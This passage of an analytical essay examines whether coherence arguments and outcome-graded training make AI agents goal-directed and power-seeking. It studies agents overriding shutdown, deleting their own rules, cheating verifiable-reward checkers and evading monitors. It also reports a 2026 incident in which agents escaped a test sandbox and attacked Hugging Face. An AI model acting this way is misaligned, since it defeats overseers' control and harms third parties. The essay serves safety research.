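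Thornley acknowledges the money-pump arguments but points out that they rely on assumptions that might be false. He mainly challenges the Completeness axiom, which rules out *preferential gaps*, cases where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when a dollar is added to the egg.

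The standard money pump for gaps starts with a choice between keeping the egg and moving on to a second choice, between the album and the egg minus a dollar. A person with gaps could move on and then take the egg minus a dollar, although she could have kept the egg and the dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, once she has turned down the egg, she can take only the album. He argues that the policy blocks every money pump for Completeness. If the agent knows in advance which trades are coming, it also never has to act against its preferences.

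Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book about money pumps, holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on parts of the decision tree that can no longer be reached. On his view, the egg can't be a reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar once the egg is unavailable. Thornley replied that he was asking what advanced AI agents will do, not what rationality requires, and that an agent with a good memory might well follow such a policy. His reply seems right about prediction, since an agent can avoid losses by remembering what it turned down, whether or not philosophers consider its reasons rational.

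Shah disputed Thornley's claim that no coherence theorems exist. He offered a small one about an agent that names a price for any switch between possible worlds. If nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, its preferences among those worlds can't be circular. He admitted that this assumes Completeness, because the agent always has a price, and he agreed that coherence arguments alone can't establish a risk from AI. Thornley replied that the theorem rules out circular preferences but doesn't yield a utility function.

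Other readers asked whether an agent that follows the policy would eventually look as if its preferences were complete. Thornley said it would, but only after turning down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, observers can detect a gap in its preferences. For example, if an agent chooses the egg over the album, then trades the egg for the album, then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar, it isn't indifferent between the egg and the album.

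An agent with a gap between being off and each of the results A, B and C would have no reason to accept even a small loss to press override. Tarsney's framework excludes this agent by assuming that agents rank the branches ahead of them without regard to their past choices. He calls expected utility maximization a substantive assumption and is skeptical that optimization will produce it.

### Favoring simple functions

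A coauthor of the reward-modeling paper told Shah that accounting for complexity could save much of the argument from coherence to goals, because a policy that responds at random to every possible history would need a lookup table too large for the physical universe. The last choice of Turner's pixel-flipping agent can depend on 49 earlier ones, each among 10,000 pixels, so its table would need more than 10^196 entries. Shah answered that someone could still build the twitching robot. A size limit therefore excludes most but not all contrived policies.

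In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez compared two programs that predict the twitching robot's behavior. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and searches for the act that best promotes whatever the robot's twitches in fact cause. The second program is longer and predicts nothing more. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modeling it as a maximizer of expected utility. Program length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount.

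He also suggested a less formal version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximizer. You could work out a chess program's next move by running its code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask what you would do if you wanted to win. Fernandez expected most systems of this kind to seek computing power and protect themselves. If we know a system's goal better than its habits, we predict it by imagining what we would do with the same goal.

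Shah replied that the informal version would also imply that harmless things are dangerous. Many people's best model of a laptop is that it wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another reader answered that danger grows with the system's strength as an optimizer, so a mouse can have goals without being a threat. A third said the definition would be hard to apply. To find out whether a proposed AI design fits it, we would have to work out the design's behavior and compare it with that of various maximizers, and by then we could probably tell directly whether the design would deceive us.

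The rule "never lie" can be written as a utility function that gives 0 to histories in which the agent lies and 1 to the rest. This function is hardly longer than one that counts paperclips, and much shorter than one that lists an agent's twitches one by one. Of the limits, simplicity therefore comes closest to excluding contrived functions while keeping ordinary rules. But because it keeps those rules, it doesn't restore the prediction that agents will seek power. The best description of an honest witness may be the rule itself, without any reference to maximizing.

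Simplicity also doesn't determine which form of the rule an agent has, because "count the days on which I don't lie", "keep a perfect record" and "don't lie now" are about equally short. Only the third gives the agent no reason to lie to stay switched on and no reason to take control of a server.

### Measuring simplicity in small environments

In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) defined a policy's coherence as a ratio they could estimate. The numerator is the probability of getting the policy by picking a reward function at random and then picking one of the policies that are optimal for it. The denominator is the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. A policy that is optimal for many reward functions scores above 1, and one that is optimal for none scores 0.

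These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, so they trained a classifier to estimate which of the two ways produced a given policy. If the two ways are equally common and the classifier assigns probability *p* to the policy having come from a reward function, the policy's coherence is *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 90% therefore gives a coherence of 9.

They counted a reward function as simple if it was sparse, meaning it rewarded few transitions between states. For each environment, they chose a random number between 1 and the total number of transitions, and gave random rewards to that many transitions. On average, about half the transitions had a reward.

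The experiment used 10,000 randomly generated environments without chance events. Each had 10 states and 4 actions, a reward one step ahead counted 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, and every state had an action that left the agent where it was. The researchers computed optimal policies for half of the environments and assigned random policies to the other half. The classifier received the environment and the policy, sometimes summarized by features such as the number of states the policy stays in forever, but not the rewards.

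Staying put was the most informative feature, followed by the number of onward connections from the states the policy visits, and then by how long the policy takes to settle into a loop. Policies that stayed put in more states were less likely to come from a reward function, and policies that visited better-connected states were more likely to. This is to be expected, because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, whereas an optimal one usually moves to a rewarding area first. Combining features improved accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

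The result agrees with Turner's theorems, which had suggested the features. It provides less evidence about simplicity, because Xu and colleagues' classifiers failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards. In environments with less structure, the optimal policies for 10,000 reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible policies, and making rewards sparser didn't change this. They also admit that moving toward a reward in a small graph may be quite different from changing the world in a way that matters for AI risk.

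Suppose that in their setting one of the four actions is a lie in every state, and the reward is −1 for lying and 0 otherwise. Of the 1,048,576 possible policies, 59,049 never lie, and all of them are optimal. If we knew that the reward had this form, each honest policy would have a coherence of about 18, while a policy that was the only optimal one for a known reward would score 1,048,576. The honest policies score low because the measure gives higher scores when fewer policies are optimal, and a rule against lying leaves three of the four actions open in every state. In the actual experiment the reward is unknown and the informative features describe how the agent moves around, so a policy that never lies would score high or low for reasons unrelated to honesty.

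*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses the same ratios to measure goal-directedness and adopts sparsity specifically to keep degenerate reward functions from explaining a policy's behavior. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* applies the approach to policies in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. Its classifiers also matched the researchers' intuitive judgments of whether new policies were coherent. That is some evidence that the measure captures what people mean by coherence, but people's intuitions may favor agents that go somewhere over agents that refrain from something.

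The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy has proposed definitions that compare a policy's performance with its simplicity. They assume less about which reward functions are likely, but Xu and colleagues note that the definitions seem impossible to compute. A participant in another online discussion suggested giving reward only at endpoints and checking whether a policy always takes the shortest path to the one it reaches. This test is easy to apply, but it would count an agent as incoherent if it took a longer path to avoid lying.

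### How far an agent would go

Even if one of these limits showed that most agents would find power useful, Thorstad's distinction between what would serve an agent's goals and what the agent is likely to pursue would still apply. He separates both from a third claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments for catastrophe need this third claim. Most people pursue money, but hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. He thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

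Tarsney shows that an expected utility maximizer will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is more powerful in every direction. Depending on the utility function, the acceptable risk could be one in two or one in a billion. He thinks the most interesting question is how likely a superintelligent agent is to seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and has much to lose by failing, and he says that answering it requires a well-motivated probability distribution over the agent's goals.

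For an agent that keeps rules, the answer depends on how we recast the rules as a utility function. Thorstad describes one dangerous kind of misalignment as "rapid swamping", in which an agent values achievable gains so highly that they outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. A large enough gain can also outweigh a finite penalty for lying, but not a side constraint against lying, because the agent never weighs the constraint against gains. A utility function that copies the constraint's verdicts also rules out lying however large the gain, but one that only approximates them may not.

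Thorstad also thinks Turner and colleagues' shutdown result addresses the wrong step in the argument. It may help predict how an agent that is trying to disempower people would respond if they tried to switch it off, but it doesn't show that the agent would try to disempower them in the first place. The theorem defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that seeks power in that sense might have a goal such as saving the whales.

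His strongest objection to counting is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. In the toy machine, replacing "off" with four harmless states gives compliance four outcomes against three for override, so the share of functions that favor override falls from 3/4 to 3/7. If this effect is real, developers have an easy way to make agents accept shutdown. If it isn't, because any sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting one shutdown state against many others wasn't good evidence either.

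Turner could reply that a developer who builds an agent with rewards over states fixes the number of states. The reply works for that agent, but few people would expect its behavior to change just because someone split one harmless state into four.

Thorstad makes the same point about people. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the possible rearrangements of these values favor robbery. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share favoring a crime to three quarters. His chance of becoming a criminal doesn't rise, because people don't acquire their values by drawing a rearrangement at random. He thinks a superintelligent agent would also need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Counting the utility functions that favor each outcome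 can't show whether he is right, because his claim is about how agents acquire values.

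## Whether training selects for goals about outcomes, 2021 to 2026

Thorstad objected to counting utility functions because agents don't acquire their values by random draw. Someone who expects capable AI systems to seek power can accept this and argue that training favors goals about outcomes, which would supply the limit that the theorems need. Writers have defended versions of this argument since 2021, and it gained prominence in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

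### Coherence as a pressure

Shah had reasoned that if every behavior fits some utility function, we can't predict anything about an agent's behavior from knowing that it maximizes one. Grace raised two objections in 2021. First, coherence could make some behaviors more likely than others, and so help us predict them, without excluding any. Second, an agent isn't coherent just because some utility function fits its behavior. Coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs, which can conflict even when its behavior looks coherent from outside.

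In her example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is worse than the $5 one. The program's choices would be optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the program really acts on preferences for having a membership, for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is giving away money it prefers to keep and has a reason to change.

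Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to move once its couple agrees.

She describes three ways such a pressure could act. An agent might revise its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might favor consistent agents, or consistent agents might outcompete the rest. She works out only the first in detail. An agent that trades a red ball for anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones will probably settle on about 12. It is unlikely to start wanting a particular sequence of trades, or something unrelated, instead. The revised agent resembles the old one but wastes less, like a company that stops rotating through three chief executives with opposed plans, so it pushes the world more effectively toward whatever it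 already favored.

Grace doesn't claim that this makes advanced AI goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years; for example, they choose inconsistently in Allais's lotteries. It is also unclear whether an incoherent agent has a reason to become coherent. Someone whose preferences over pizza toppings are circular can pay for a series of trades and end up with the topping she started with. She has lost money, but by her own preferences each trade was an improvement. A contributor to an online discussion asked why she should correct herself because of one of these judgments and ignore the others.

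Grace also concedes that an agent that trades 15 blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and 10 on other days faces no such pressure, since it may value Tuesday's red balls more. The same is true of an agent that wants money and also wants not to lie for it. The makers of such an agent may still want to change it. If you won't pay $13 for a red ball and your assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you have wasted money. But that pressure comes from what the makers want, and makers who want an honest assistant would push it toward honesty instead.

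### From weak goals to strong ones

Shah answered under Grace's essay that he had been attacking a different inference. He accepted that an agent that cares about things has reason to pursue them consistently. What he denied was that we can infer from an agent's intelligence that it cares about anything. Grace then split the argument into steps:

1. We will have superintelligent machines.
2. They will weakly have goals, meaning that they have some drive toward something at least some of the time.
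3. Anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer, and so to have goals strongly.
4. We will therefore have superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

Shah called step 2 relatively weak and said that step 3 made sense, although he didn't know how large its effect was. The two largely agreed after that. Grace described a pull toward goal-directedness that probably doesn't affect agents with no goals and affects other agents with unknown strength. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project she contributed to, likewise separates what coherence logically requires from what tends to accompany it.

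Shah's doubts about step 2 rested on examples such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He wrote that it was at best questionable whether GPT-3 cared about things. These examples are weaker evidence now that developers train models to complete long tasks. Shah had already said in comments on his essay that he had come to think deep reinforcement learning was more likely to produce powerful AI, and so thought such AI was more likely to be goal-directed. He added that it wasn't clear that this kind of training leads to goal-directed systems.

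Ngo's more basic objection to step 3 was that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. If we infer the utility function from behavior, every agent has one, and Grace hadn't said how to find it inside the agent. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they run out. Health is real, and theorems about health points may hold within the game, but a doctor can't learn from them what a healthy liver is like.

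Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if someone proved that the best way to sort the wounded involves giving each patient points, that would be a major advance in medicine, even if "damage" remained vague. Ngo agreed that the points could help with sorting patients, but expected trouble if engineers used them to design an artificial liver. His objection means that we need evidence about the mechanisms inside a particular system before we can say which of its preferences conflict. The pressure Grace describes could still be real, since the couple in the second car disagree whether or not we can put numbers on their disagreement.

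### What happens to a rule under this pressure

An agent can have both a rule and a goal, and it isn't obvious which one a revision would favor. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (December 2021), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished preferences about how the world will be in the future from all other preferences, such as those about how events unfold. An agent with only the first kind has reason to resist its operators whenever their corrections would lead to a future it likes less. Byrnes concluded that a powerful AI that accepts correction must also care about something besides future states, and he considered giving it both kinds of preference.

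One reader of Shah's essay argued that such mixtures are unstable because any goal-directed part of an AI will tend to eliminate the rest and then maximize expected utility. Shah thought this seemed right, but he was wary of talking about "parts" of an AI and said a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the AI.

The machine that must not send false reports shows why that assumption matters. Suppose it also has the goal of earning money, but only by means its rule permits. On day 1 it can edit its own program to remove the rule before day 2, when a false report would earn $100. Three versions of the rule give different results.

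| Rule | Deletes the rule for $100? | Takes control of the server to keep an intruder from altering it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't send a false report now | Yes | No reason to |
| Don't send a false report now, and don't change yourself so that you will send one | No | No reason to |
| Keep a perfect record | No | Yes |

The machine with the narrowest rule deletes that rule, as the reader predicted, because editing its program isn't a false report and the money goal favors the edit. The perfect-record machine protects its rule but still has its earlier reason to take control of the server. The middle version avoids both problems because its rule covers only what the machine does now and counts tampering with the rule as a breach. It doesn't protect the rule from changes made by other people, which is what operators would want if they needed to correct the machine.

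A goal therefore leads a machine to abolish a rule only when the rule leaves it free to do so. Whether trained systems learn this narrow kind of rule or a wider one that also forbids abolishing the rule is an empirical question. Coherence favors neither, since a single utility function over histories can represent the wider rule in this case.

### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar ask whether the tendency to seek power, which Turner and colleagues found for most reward functions, persists after training has ruled out some of those functions. They define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They prove that if the trained agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely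 to avoid shutdown.

Suppose the toy machine's developers trained it on office tasks and never gave it a shutdown order. Training would then fix much of its utility function, but any values for the four end states "off", A, B and C would still fit the training record. If every arrangement of those values is equally likely, the earlier three-to-one majority for override remains.

This improves on counting all possible functions, because the developers' choices now affect the prediction. If they had included shutdown orders in training and rewarded compliance, only functions that rate "off" highest would fit the training record, and the machine would comply. The prediction holds only when the new situation differs from those in training.

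For an agent with rules, Krakovna and Kramar's result depends mostly on their simplifying assumptions. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that a reward function can represent this goal, and that the goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. They also follow Turner and colleagues in attaching rewards to states. If rewards in the toy machine attach to full histories instead, a majority of reward functions no longer favors override.

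The assumption of a random draw is also doubtful. Suppose training covered 20 kinds of order and rewarded obedience to each. "Obey every order" fits that record. So does "obey orders of these 20 kinds, but override a shutdown order", which seems a much stranger thing to learn, yet a uniform draw treats the two as equally likely. But "get the task done" also fits the record and is just as simple as "obey every order", and a machine that learned it would override a shutdown order if shutting down left the task unfinished. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two simple goals the machine will learn, so it leaves open whether the machine will follow rules or care only about results.

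### An argument in two parts

A 2026 exchange under Shah's essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, discussed the same gap. Yudkowsky wrote that the essay had completely missed how the argument works. He argued that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalize giving up resources in circular trades, and that evolution has done the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they rank what they want. An agent could in theory have an enormous preference for histories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky wrote that reinforcement learning would "crush out" such preferences. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as a case in which agents were coherent enough to succeed at something difficult.

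Another participant replied that the argument needs two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to an agent, then a highly competent version of it will seek survival, resources and control.

On this reading, Shah showed only that part 1 is necessary. Someone who wanted to avoid all planning and act at random could satisfy that desire perfectly without seeking anything. The participant accepted that Yudkowsky had now given a reason for part 1, that developers train AI systems on outcomes, but thought his earlier writings had assumed it without argument. A commenter on *a simple toy coherence theorem* had asked for the same missing argument, that building a superintelligence means drawing from the restricted class of utility functions that look dangerous.

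The reply to Yudkowsky expressed a very strong default expectation that powerful AIs will care almost exclusively about outcomes, and did not argue that AI will be harmless. But its author saw no airtight theorem proving that expectation, and thought the possibility that AIs could also care about other things was important for alignment research. Byrnes similarly argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that technical alignment is hard, but explains why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and names "consequentialist preferences" as one of three points on which they differ.

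Some of the exchange was about terminology. One participant wanted "coherence arguments" to also cover the claim about training, while another said the phrase had always referred only to the consistency of agents who already pursue outcomes. The substantive disagreement was about an imaginary stock market run by high school students who don't care about ending the class with play money and only want prices to show their favorite numbers. Their trades leave obvious opportunities for profit, so the market looks incoherent. The objection was that these students soon run out of money, and traders with consistent strategies then set the prices.

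That objection is right about a market with fixed budgets, if somebody in the class wants the money. It carries over to AI only where keeping a rule leaves an agent worse off and nobody makes up the loss. A developer can keep running an honest system that is less profitable than a dishonest one, just as a teacher could give the students more play money. Whether developers would do so under competition is disputed. The two-part version lists a race to the bottom, careless developers and the details of current training methods among the possible grounds for part 1, and notes that each has counterarguments.

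Training might also select for goals about outcomes because systems that have them are useful. A reviewer of Shah's essay argued that people will need systems capable of sophisticated long-term plans to defend themselves against dangerous AI, and that making such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah answered that a system can find plans without pursuing anything itself, as Google Maps does. The reviewer replied that Google Maps works within a map that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any good model will include the fact that resources are useful. This reply supports the claim that the system would know resources are useful, but a system can know that money would help without wanting what the money would buy. Shah drew this distinction when he described a robot whose knowledge doesn't affect its movements.

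In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, a developer needn't give a system a human conscience or remove its interest in outcomes, as long as the system reliably refuses certain acts when they become available. This bears on how much of part 1 matters for safety.

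### What grading by results removes

Both sides had in mind a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that a model makes hundreds of attempts at a task whose answer a program can check. Training then reinforces every step of each attempt that reached the right answer. Because the program checks only the final answer, training rewards an attempt that cheated as strongly as one that did the work.

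This method removes preferences that lower the pass rate, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a model takes an honest route in 90% of its attempts and cheats in the rest. Honest attempts pass the checker 60% of the time, and cheating attempts 90%. After each round, the model uses each kind of route in proportion to the passes it produced. The odds of honesty start at 9 to 1 and shrink by a third each round, so after ten rounds the model is honest in only about 14% of its attempts.

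A model that spends some of its attempts going in circles until time runs out fails all of those attempts, so in this calculation the habit disappears after a single round. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore convincing for the strange preferences he describes. A rule against cheating disappears only because cheating passes more often. If honest attempts and cheating ones passed equally often, the model would stay honest in 90% of its attempts however long the training lasted. Grading by results puts pressure on a rule in proportion to how much breaking it raises the pass rate in training.

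Developers can also grade the model's conduct. If a monitor catches half of the cheating attempts that would have passed, the pass rate for cheating falls to 45%, and after ten rounds the model is honest more than 99% of the time. This assumes the model can't tell which attempts the monitor will catch. If it can, training favors the attempts the monitor misses.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks training does select for goals about outcomes. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

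The calculation describes the model's habits, which do not by themselves show that it has a goal. A participant in the discussion of Shah's essay imagined a chess program that learns to search so widely that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system then shuts down other programs, which frees memory for the search and helps the chess program win more games. Training would reinforce this strategy even though the chess program has no information about the other programs. The strategy would look like a drive for resources, but it would stop on a computer with plenty of memory, where an agent that wanted to win at any cost might look for other advantages.

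A high score is also a narrower outcome than those in Bostrom's argument. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to survive after the task ends, though it may want computing power or secrecy in the meantime. The toy model can't show whether training on many tasks makes an agent care about each score separately or gives it a lasting concern with success in general.

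### What the Hugging Face incident can show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their testing environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls this a textbook case of an AI pursuing goals based on task success in unintended ways. The essay also mentions, as mitigating facts, that the test was about hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual guardrails so they wouldn't interfere.

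The agents' aim is less clear than the essay suggests. According to the essay, the AI thought Hugging Face might have the answer key. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. In both accounts the agents were pursuing an outcome, but the first implies that they wanted to cheat on particular questions, while the second implies something closer to general information-gathering.

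The incident is strong evidence that these agents, in these conditions, had no firm rule against breaking into other people's systems, but only weak evidence that they cared about nothing except results. They may instead have had some reluctance that a large enough gain could outweigh. Suppose these three hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, and that the chance of an attack was 90% if the agents cared only about results, 60% if they were reluctant and 1% if they had a firm rule. These figures are invented for illustration. After the attack, the probability of a firm rule is less than 1%, the probability of reluctance is about 40%, and the probability that the agents cared only about results has risen from 33% to about 60%.

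Yudkowsky's use of the incident fits this pattern. Agents with random preferences over histories would be very unlikely to sustain a long attack, so the incident is evidence against them. But Shah never expected anyone to build such agents. The more likely alternatives are agents that pursue results within limits, and we can detect a limit only by seeing what an agent does when breaking it would help. In July, many of the usual limits may have been among the guardrails that OpenAI switched off.

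Christiano notes that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. They may have had limits that stopped them, or their goal may have been too small to require more. For example, an agent that wants only to understand a scorer can stop once it does.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board they had set up, of which about 700 joined the attack. This split doesn't establish that the same training produces different attitudes to breaking in, because some of the other 500 or so may have had other work to do, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so their decisions weren't independent. A better test would give separate copies of a model the same task and the same chance to break into a system, and vary only how much breaking in would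 help. If the share that broke in rose steadily with the gain, a finite penalty would describe the copies better than a constraint. If the share stayed near zero however large the gain, they would be behaving as if under a constraint, at least over the range of gains tested.
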